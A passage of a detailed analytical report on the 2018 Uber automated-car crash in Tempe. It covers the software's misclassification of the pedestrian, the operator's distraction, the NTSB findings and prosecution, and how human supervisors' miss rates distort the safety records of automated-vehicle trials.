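| 0.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounds as the software starts to slow the car gently |
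| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed a little, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

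Uber later reran the crash in a simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### How the operator became the last safeguard

The software did not brake hard even after it recognised the danger. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second before acting, during which a car travelling at 43 mph covers about 60 feet. This pause, which Uber called "action suppression", gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over.

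If the danger remained after the pause, the software calculated whether the braking Uber allowed could still prevent a collision. If so, it braked; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber said it added the pause because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. In signal detection terms, Uber gave the software a strict criterion for emergency braking and relied on the operator to catch the resulting misses. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document from the investigation, calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. But the software didn't signal to the operator when the pause began. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

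The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The technical obstacle to leaving Volvo's system on was real,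 but Uber and Volvo had removed it within nine months. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on.

Uber had taken the second operator out of the car five months before the crash, so Vasquez was the only remaining protection against a hazard the company knew about. Uber's software was not designed to anticipate jaywalkers, and the company trained its operators to watch for them and expected them to handle these situations. Operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

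### Where Vasquez was looking

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads that night and was moving for 31.5 of them. While it was moving, Vasquez spent nearly 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9.

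The operator's longest glance away from the road during the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car doing 45 mph to cover a third of a mile. It happened on the same section of Mill Avenue, about 23 and a half minutes before the crash.

Most of the time, Vasquez looked back and forth between the console and the road. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a feature based partly on interviews with her and her colleagues, puts her average downward glance at 2.56 seconds. The glance that began six seconds before impact lasted five seconds. If it had been of average length, she would have looked up with about 3.4 seconds left, probably in time to see Herzberg and stop.

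A habit of short glances could therefore have continued for many laps without causing harm, and each glance could have made the next seem safer. That would fit the feedback loop Parasuraman and Manzey described in 2010, in which people who encounter no trouble conclude that they can check less. But the NTSB's glance data come from a single trip, so they can't show whether Vasquez had looked down less when she was new to the job.

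#### Whether an attentive driver would have stopped

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The four-second estimate is for a driver who saw her as soon as the radar detected her. The NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have seen her that soon, because the car was still on the curve, where people tend to look along their own lane.

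The shorter time starts when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. Herzberg had just entered the left-hand through lane and was clearly visible to anyone looking ahead. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped before reaching her.

This looks slightly cautious. With the braking force the police measured on that road, the car would have stopped from 44 mph in about 70 feet, so a driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds after the curve and still stopped in time.

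Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, disputes the NTSB's conclusion in *Death By Uber 4*, the last part of his long critique of the crash investigations. He argues that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, because she was wearing dark clothes, pushing a dark bicycle and approaching from the side in an unlikely place. He also says the police measured visibility incorrectly. In their test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The test showed that the lighting was good enough to see her, but not how soon a driver at 45 mph would notice someone they weren't expecting.

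Green concludes that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". His main reason is that people supervising a reliable automated car become less alert and respond more slowly, so very few would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road. That may be true, but if a few would have avoided her, looking away still made the crash more likely. A driver could also have made the impact less severe without stopping completely. By a rough calculation, full braking from one second before the impact would have cut the car's speed from 39 mph to less than 20.

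### Complacency or a decision to look away

According to the NTSB, Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Green and Wired both count the fatal lap as the 73rd, which would mean she had finished 72. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode across all its test sites. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian.

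In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed Vasquez's frequent glances at a phone to "automation complacency" brought on by the 73 successful trips.

Her own laps were weak grounds for confidence. If the chance of hitting someone had been as high as 1 in 24 per lap, she would still have had about a 5 percent chance of completing 72 laps without a collision. The same calculation for the fleet's 50,000 runs gives a risk of about 1 in 17,000 per run, but operators stepped in when necessary on those runs, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk when an operator isn't looking.

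The laps were probably more eventful than Landsberg and Green suggest. Uber's cars in Arizona reportedly needed about one intervention per lap, so Vasquez had probably taken over from the software many times. On the night of the crash she had done so once, for about ten seconds. She may have learned from experience that the car made mistakes but that nobody got hurt.

Other operators told Wired that concentrating had been easier in the early days, when the cars misbehaved often and dramatically. It became harder once the cars drove better and each operator worked alone. These are a few people's memories, recorded after a notorious crash, but they fit the results of the experiments on reliable automation.

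There is more direct evidence that Vasquez chose to do something other than monitor the car. About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera recorded her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console. Records from the streaming service Hulu show that her account began playing *The Voice*, a television talent show, at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. The show stopped at 9:59, a minute after the crash. A vigilance decrement can't explain why she started the show, because she had not yet begun monitoring the car. The NTSB described the 26.5-second glance as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

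A colleague's experience shows how deliberate phone use can turn into a lapse of attention. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself for it. His managers then showed him video in which he was still typing on his phone as the car drove on. He had no memory of this, and told Wired that he had looked at the phone much more than he realised. Uber fired him. He and another operator fired over a photograph both said they would not have taken the pictures with a colleague in the car. Their accounts suggest that being alone, as well as the car's good record, influenced how operators behaved.

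Complacency and distraction are compatible explanations, since complacency is a reason for checking too little and watching a show is one way of checking too little. To find out whether the car's record caused the distraction, investigators would have to know what Vasquez would have done without it. They could approximate this by comparing her glances in her first week alone in the car with those in her last, or her glances in autonomous mode with those while driving by hand.

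Uber rarely checked its operators' video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and late in 2017 Uber had given her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, qualities it could judge without checking whether she was watching the road.

The NTSB had strong evidence that Vasquez was distracted, but it had to infer complacency from her history and from research on other people. Its finding that complacency typically leads to this kind of distraction may well be right, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that Vasquez would have been just as willing to watch the show on her second lap of the test route as on her last.

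### The NTSB's probable cause and its critics

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed what had contributed:

- Uber had not assessed the risks of its testing properly, had supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate way of dealing with complacency. The NTSB traced all three failings to a poor safety culture.
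- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which can distort perception and judgement.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

Under its own regulations, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. But few readers will know this, and Green expects most to conclude simply that Vasquez was to blame.

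Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis and is therefore astonished by its conclusion. He argues that if people monitor reliable automation as badly as the NTSB wrote, Vasquez's inattention was a normal response to conditions Uber had created, and the investigators should have traced the cause back to Uber. He also repeats Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that "complacency" merely relabels the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

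Green suspects that the NTSB named Vasquez as the cause because she was the last person who could have prevented the crash. He cites a 2009 review which found that the agency had named a person as the cause in 26 of 27 accidents. But if the probable cause is whatever came last, Herzberg's decision to cross and the software's failure to recognise her should qualify too. The NTSB listed Herzberg's decision only as a contributing factor. It criticised the software in its findings but left it out of the statement of cause. Green would instead ask who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death. His answer is Uber, which had months to plan its tests, and Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass.

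There is a good case that the NTSB's distinction between a cause and a contributing factor is arbitrary. The crash depended on an inattentive operator, software that didn't recognise a pedestrian, and a car with its factory automatic emergency braking switched off. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe, and nothing in the physics makes one of them the main cause.

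He is less convincing when he calls Vasquez's behaviour "an inevitable result of her circumstances". Even the worse group in the 1993 experiment caught a third of the failures, and most of the students who had an aid in the life-support simulation rejected its wrong diagnosis. A company with hundreds of operators can safely predict that some will stop watching, but that doesn't mean any particular operator has no choice, especially about whether to start a television show. One of the operators Uber had fired over a photograph told Wired that what Vasquez did was far worse than his own offence.

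That prediction counts heavily against Uber, however. An operator can control only her own attention, while Uber decided how many people sat in each car, how often anyone checked the video and what the software did in an emergency. Those decisions affected the risk on every trip. Five days before the crash, according to Wired, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, warned executives and lawyers by email that some operators seemed badly trained and that in February they had damaged a car almost every other day. He wanted Uber to bring back the second operator and drastically reduce the number of cars on the road.

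Landsberg accused Uber's managers of complacency as well, writing that they had removed the second operator because the tests were going so well. Uber attributed the change to a simpler tablet. If Landsberg is right, a good record can lead a company to drop its safeguards just as it can lead an operator to stop watching, and the company's decision affects many more trips.

### The case against Vasquez

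Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that it would have been difficult to avoid and that Uber was probably not at fault, although she did not rule out charges against the operator. After Hulu handed over its records in May 2018, the police called the crash "entirely avoidable". They calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching the road.

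Wired reports that a technical program manager also called the detective in charge. In a recorded 48-minute conversation, he said he worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. In his view, Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to put as many cars as possible on the road.

Prosecutors in Yavapai County took over the review of Uber's liability because prosecutors in Tempe's own county had a potential conflict of interest. About a year after the crash, the Yavapai prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within days of her death, and later settled with her parents and son.

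Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The case depended partly on which of her two phones she had been looking at, and there are three accounts of where the phones were.

| Account | Personal phone | Work phone | What Vasquez was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez, to the NTSB in 2018 | In her purse | On the passenger seat | Uber's tablet |
| The NTSB's findings | At the bottom of the centre console | Location not established | The personal phone |
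| Her lawyers, in 2023 | On the passenger seat, playing the show | On her right knee | A messaging program for Uber's staff |

LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the driver's lawyers said she was listening to a show and reading work messages.

The tablet's log contradicts what she told the NTSB, because it shows that she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes of the trip. It is harder to choose between the other two accounts. The camera did not show where the phone was during the drive, and a glance at her right knee would look almost the same as a glance at the lower console. Sperling (2018) reports in *Fortune* that police saw her "smirk or laugh at various points" in the video, which fits either watching a show or listening to one. Her lawyers' account conflicts with her earlier statement that her personal phone was in her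 purse.

If the lawyers were right, Vasquez was at least trying to do part of her job, and Uber may have encouraged operators to read messages during a shift. But Uber's rules banned handling any phone at the wheel, including a work phone, and either way she could not see Herzberg while looking away from the road. Green thinks the dispute misses the point and would rather ask why she felt comfortable looking away at all. That question is more useful to anyone designing a trial of an automated system, although a court judging her negligence would reasonably care what she was doing.

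Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, so no jury decided between the accounts. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE (2023) reports. Her conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, meaning the court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer said that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. He asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

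*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether anyone can reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to respond. But Uber had told its operators to watch the road themselves rather than wait for an alert, and the NTSB estimated that watching the road would have given Vasquez at least two seconds to respond.

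#### The moral crumple zone

Some people see this case as an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish used it for situations in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

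The term describes the legal outcome in Tempe well. Uber paid settlements and lost its permission to test in Arizona, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. According to Wired, Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators three days after the crash that the software had detected Herzberg but that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. This accurately described how Uber had designed the test, and it was also a convenient defence.

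It fits less well as a description of Vasquez's control over the car. She could have braked at any moment, so she had real control over the last few seconds. But she had very little control over how much depended on her braking, because she couldn't make the software warn her earlier, switch Volvo's automatic braking back on or put a colleague in the next seat.

Prosecuting operators is also unlikely to keep many of them attentive. The threat of dismissal did not keep all of Uber's operators off their phones, and an operator who doesn't expect a crash has little reason to worry about the penalty for causing one. The prospect of a charge against the company might have done more, because a few managers could have restored the second operator or ordered regular camera checks for the whole fleet. But that possible deterrent effect doesn't show that Uber had committed a crime under Arizona law.

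### What the NTSB asked of regulators

At the time of the crash, nobody outside Uber was checking whether its operators paid attention. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person inside without applying for permission, as long as they followed the laws that applied to any other car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, published guidance but no requirements. The guidance only encouraged developers to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement was "reasonable and appropriate".

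NHTSA also invited developers to send in a report on their approach to safety. By the time the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, only 16 had done so, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. NHTSA did not publish any evaluation of the reports.

In letters sent that December, the NTSB (2019) asked for several changes that concerned operators' attention:

- NHTSA should make these reports compulsory for anyone testing on public roads. It should also evaluate them continually, and check that each developer had suitable safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the operator's engagement.
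- Arizona should require an application before testing, with a plan for managing the risk of inattentive operators and for preventing crashes or making them less severe. A group of experts should review each application before the state issued a permit.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, should tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same process.

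The NTSB also asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

These recommendations made the developer responsible for explaining in advance how it would keep its operators watching the road. They did not say how a regulator would know whether the plan was working. An expert group could have approved Uber's 2017 rules on paper, because their weakness was that Uber rarely checked whether operators followed them. A useful plan would have to include regular measurements of where operators look, which NHTSA could have reviewed in its continuing evaluation if it had asked for them.

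The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Pennsylvania had acted before the NTSB made them. In July 2018 the state published guidance that asked developers how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Applying was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state did so. Arizona had changed nothing by November 2019, and other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had.

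In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports covered collisions, but not operators who looked away without hitting anything. Uber had expected to complete its safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a competitor. California tightened its rules in 2026, but its count of system failures still depends on the test driver noticing them.

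## How inattention undermines both purposes of a supervised stage

About a year after the Tempe crash, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk published *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They argued that before a developer tests an unfinished car among the public, it should write a safety case for its human supervision, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence. The developer would have to show that the supervisor is alert enough to respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car fails in a way a person can effectively supervise. A much-improved car may not meet this last condition even with a good driver, because it may now fail too rarely to hold the driver's attention.

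### Failure rate times miss rate

Koopman and Osyk treat the car and its driver as one combined system. The failures that get past both of them include the car's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the driver fails to deal with its failures. If f is the number of failures per 10,000 hours and m is the monitor's miss rate, then

uncaught failures = f × m

If m stayed the same, uncaught failures would fall in proportion to f. If m rises as the system improves, they fall only when m grows by a smaller factor than f shrinks. The invented figures below, all per 10,000 hours, show how uncaught failures might not fall even when f does.

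| Phase of the trial | Failures | Miss rate | Uncaught | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| Middle | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Late | 2 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the middle phase the system fails a fifth as often as it did at the start, but the monitor misses six times as large a share of the failures, so slightly more get through than at the start. By the late phase the system fails a fiftieth as often as it did at the start and the miss rate is only 12 times as high, so the public is much safer.

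The danger has a limit, because nobody can miss more than 100 percent of failures. Once this system fails fewer than five times per 10,000 hours, it does less harm than in the early phase even if the monitor is asleep. However, a monitor who starts out vigilant can get worse by a larger factor. Someone who misses 5 percent of failures at first could become 20 times worse, while someone who misses half can only become twice as bad. With the more vigilant monitor, the system might therefore have to improve 20-fold before the public was certain to be safer than at the start.

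Koopman and Osyk also expected the middle of a trial to be the most dangerous part, when the car fails too rarely to keep the driver attentive but too often to be safe without one. They warned developers against relaxing supervision as the car improves, and thought it should become more rigorous then. But they illustrated this with hypothetical curves, and whether the middle is the most dangerous part depends heavily on the numbers. If the monitor in the table missed 20 percent of failures in the middle phase, only four would get through, and the system would have become safer at every step.

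Laboratory results don't settle whether miss rates in real use rise fast enough to offset the drop in failures. When Wolfe and his colleagues made targets 50 times rarer, the miss rate only roughly quadrupled, so searchers still missed far fewer targets in total. At the miss rates in the 1993 monitoring experiments, however, a complacent person with the better automation would let through about as many failures as an alert person with the worse automation.

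As the system improved and failures became rarer, a monitor who adjusted only as much as signal detection theory recommends would also miss fewer failures in total, at least in the cases calculated earlier. A dangerous middle phase therefore occurs only if attention falls faster than that, as it might if the monitor started watching videos.

### A record that improves too quickly

Much less is needed to bias the record, since any rise in the miss rate will do so if most missed failures do no visible harm. The record then contains about f × (1 − m) failures, which in the example is 95, then 14, then 0.8. The system seems to have improved about 119-fold, when it has actually improved 50-fold.

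The record is also least accurate in the late phase, when the developer most needs it. It leaves out 5 percent of failures in the early phase and 60 percent in the late one. Suppose a regulator lets systems run unsupervised if they fail no more than once per 10,000 hours. This system would pass with a recorded rate of 0.8 failures per 10,000 hours, although its true rate is 2, and nobody would be there to catch its failures once the monitor left.

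A system's record can improve even when the system hasn't. If a system keeps failing 20 times per 10,000 hours while its monitor's miss rate rises from 30 to 60 percent, the number of recorded failures drops from 14 to 8. Even if the system gets worse and fails 30 times, the number still drops, to 12.

Counting the missed failures that cause visible harm would correct the record only a little. If one missed failure in ten left a dent or an injury, the late record would rise from 0.8 to 0.92 and the apparent improvement would still be about 104-fold. Takeovers understate the failure rate because the driver misses some failures. A developer could instead count only crashes, which are hard to overlook, but the number of crashes in a supervised trial also depends on the driver. In *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020), Koopman points out that a test car's safety on the road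 depends mostly on how well its driver supervises it. Crash counts therefore also understate the failure rate, because they omit failures the driver catches.

Koopman concludes that disengagements are "exactly the wrong metric" for the safety of road tests. The danger comes when a driver should take over and doesn't, and these failures are much harder to count. He wants companies to measure how often they happen, since a driver who performs well on the day of a driving test may not keep it up through six months of dull work.

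Inattention also weakens the statistical case for a system with a spotless record. Suppose failures occur independently at a steady rate f per mile, and nobody records any in n miles. If the monitor misses a share m of failures and those leave no trace, the chance of such a record is e^(−fn(1−m)). The highest failure rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing it is

f = 3 / (n(1 − m))

The California DMV requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles in each phase of testing. If the monitor catches every failure, having no recorded failures over that distance would be reasonable evidence that the car fails less than once in about 17,000 miles. If the monitor misses 60 percent of failures, the same record would support only a claim of less than once in about 6,700 miles, and the company would need to drive 125,000 miles with no recorded failures to make the stronger claim. If nobody knows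 the miss rate and it could be close to 100 percent, the record sets no useful limit on the failure rate.

### How the record and attention affect each other

Monitors don't know the true failure rate either. In the late phase of the example, a monitor who judged the system by the failures they caught would think it was two and a half times as good as it is. They might then watch less closely, catch fewer failures and think even more highly of the system.

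This loop can level off while the monitor is still catching some failures. Suppose recorded failures fall by 10 percent, and the monitor relaxes and catches 2 percent fewer of the failures that occur. That lowers the record by another 2 percent, then by about 0.4 percent, and the total decline settles at around 12 percent. If the share of failures caught fell by the same percentage as the record, each further drop would be as large as the last and the decline wouldn't settle. Researchers would have to measure how strongly monitors respond to a drop in recorded failures to know which case is more realistic.

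Managers see the same record and can cut supervision in response. If Landsberg was right that Uber removed the second operator from its cars because testing was going well, the good record led to a higher miss rate in every car at once.

Developers can also use a good record to justify putting more cars on the road. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a cautious way of doing this, in which evidence of safe operation supports each increase in scale. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, gives an example in which a developer runs one car for a year without a mishap and gains enough confidence for five more car-years. If those also go well, the developer has six car-years of experience, which can support another 30.

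The calculation depends on having good reasons to trust the system before it drives its first mile, and the basic model assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings will change. A supervisor whose attention is fading breaks that assumption. Strigini warns that a driver's effectiveness as the last line of defence is hard to assess and likely to decline. In the invented example, a developer that ran five times as many hours in the middle phase as in the early one would increase the number of uncaught failures from 5 to 30.

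Koopman describes a related method in the blog series that includes *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020). Software companies have long tested a program every week, fixed the bugs they found and released it when the weekly number became low enough. Koopman suggests that developers of self-driving cars track "surprises", or situations the designers hadn't known they needed to handle, in the same way. A company can repeat the same software test each week, so a fall in bugs probably means fewer remain, but finding surprises on the road depends partly on a person whose effort may change from week to week. Koopman recognises this, and says infrequent surprises are reassuring only if the company is really looking for them, including those that did no immediate harm.

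### Failures that announce themselves

The calculation so far assumes the monitor has to notice each failure unaided. If the system gives timely warning of some failures, attention matters mainly for the rest. In the middle phase of the example, a system that warned of half its failures early enough for anyone to respond would have three uncaught failures instead of six. Koopman and Osyk thought even a fairly disengaged driver might be adequate for a mature system that rarely fails and detects nearly all its own failures.

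By contrast, the Tempe car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, according to the NTSB. It wrongly predicted where Herzberg was going and could not detect the error until it was too late to warn anyone.

Most failures that test drivers deal with seem to be silent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that drivers initiated an average of 86 percent of the disengagements in California's reports for 2022 and 2023. Some of these drivers were only being cautious, so the share of real failures that were silent may be lower. But the reports also omit silent failures that drivers missed, which would raise the share. If drivers missed 30 percent of silent failures, and every reported disengagement was a real failure, the true share would be about 90 percent.

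### Reviewing the logs

A test car records what its sensors detected and what its software decided, so a developer can look for missed failures after the drive. The usual review, however, covers only the occasions when the driver took over. A report by the research organisation RAND explains that developers can examine a failure after the driver has intervened, to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. This is a sensible way to identify unnecessary takeovers. According to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, companies tell their drivers to take over whenever they have any concern about safety, and often there turns out to have been no problem. But while such a review can remove unnecessary takeovers from the record, it can't add failures that the driver missed.

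Searching the whole log is more useful. Koopman suggests counting near misses, such as passing too close to a cyclist, and times when the car ran a stop sign or made a pedestrian step back. He would also count disagreements between sensors and cases where an object "flickers between classifications", even if the car behaved safely.

Uber's software did this with Herzberg and may have done the same with jaywalkers on earlier trips, since Uber's operators reported encountering them occasionally. An attentive operator might not have recorded it, because the NTSB found that Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. A search of the logs could have found the problem without relying on the operators.

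A developer can also use two separate searches to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the monitor catches 14 failures and a log review finds 10, including 7 that the monitor also caught. The monitor caught 7 of the 10 failures in the log review, so it seems to have caught about 70% of all failures, and the total is probably about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20. The two searches found 17 different failures between them, so both probably missed about 3.

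The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious failures. If 9 of the reviewer's 10 failures were already in the monitor's record, the same calculation would give fewer than 16. The log also shows the world as the software detected it, so a pedestrian the sensors missed may not appear in it. Planted faults avoid some of these problems because the developer knows in advance how many were planted.

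### Failures that are hard for both

A monitor's miss rate can rise even if the monitor pays as much attention as before. Suppose 90 of the 100 early failures are obvious and the monitor catches them all, while 10 are subtle and the monitor misses half. The miss rate is 5 percent. The developer then fixes the causes of all the obvious failures, leaving the 10 subtle ones. The monitor still misses five, so the miss rate is now 50 percent. Recorded failures have fallen 19-fold, from 95 to 5, while actual failures have fallen only tenfold, from 100 to 10.

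This is probably common, because developers learn mostly about the failures that somebody catches. It also means that a rising miss rate doesn't prove complacency, and that a camera watching the driver's eyes wouldn't detect the problem. If Green is right that many attentive drivers would also have hit Herzberg, her crossing was hard for both the software and a human driver.

The strongest argument for keeping a person in the loop assumes that the person's errors and the system's are only weakly correlated. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), which acknowledges this, considers a person who spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70 percent. A hazard gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens 20 percent × 30 percent = 6 percent of the time. If the assistant misses every hazard the person misses, it happens 20 percent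 of the time, and the assistant adds nothing. The benefit can be real, though. The paper also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

People who see a system's answer can copy its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. The model had answered 76 of them wrongly. Seeing the model's outputs helped people considerably on the questions it had got right, but didn't help meaningfully on those it had got wrong, where people adopted its answers more often than not. Answering questions is different from watching a car, but human judgement was most needed on the questions the model had got wrong.

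*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents for business use, cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It therefore says developers must either measure the success rate of human review or state it openly as an assumption. That advice is relevant to many developers, because 74 percent of the 86 deployed agent systems in a study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) relied mainly on people for evaluation.

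### When the system is already safer than the person

A system may eventually become so reliable that a monitor's inattention hardly matters. The monitor may even do harm, since taking over suddenly can cause a crash. In one of the 37 incidents Uber recorded before Tempe, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, although this may well have prevented something worse. In the late phase of the invented example, the monitor prevents only 0.8 failures per 10,000 hours. If mistaken takeovers caused more harm than those failures would have, the public would be safer without a monitor.

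It is hard to know when a system has reached this point. Strigini cites a calculation by RAND researchers that a car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills no more than about one person per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for an average human driver. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Strong evidence from design and simulation can reduce the distance, to about a quarter in one of Strigini's examples, but only if the confidence placed in that evidence is justified.

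If a person were supervising, even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car and its supervisor were safe together. To learn how safe the car is alone, the developer also has to know which accidents the supervisor prevented and which of the car's errors the supervisor missed without any harm resulting. The developer therefore still needs a good estimate of the supervisor's miss rate after the public no longer needs the supervisor's protection.

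## Field studies of drivers supervising assisted cars, 2018 to 2026

Researchers can't safely make a car fail in traffic to see whether its driver notices, so they have little direct evidence of how often drivers miss failures on public roads. But they can put cameras in cars to record where drivers look and what they do with their hands. Most of this research concerns assisted cars, driven by members of the public who spend weeks with the same car rather than a few hours.

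### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After half an hour, the researchers staged a failure in which the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

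Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues also tried telling drivers what the system could not do and that they were responsible for supervising it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood they needed to act.

These drivers may have waited for the car to brake, as some of de Waard's simulator drivers probably did. Some may have assumed that the researchers would not put them in real danger, so the share might be lower on a public road. But the result means that monitoring a driver's hands and eyes is not enough to determine whether the driver is ready to step in.

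### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation, worked with MIT to study how drivers' behaviour changes over a month. They lent drivers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within a lane.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. The ten drivers who used Pilot Assist were at first disengaged about as often with it as without it. After a month of using it, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Much of the increase came from drivers taking their hands off the wheel,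 which doesn't prove that they had stopped watching the road.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an updated version of those ten drivers' data (group A) and added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. It used video from 139 hours of highway driving to measure how often drivers were doing something else with their hands and eyes, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

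| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

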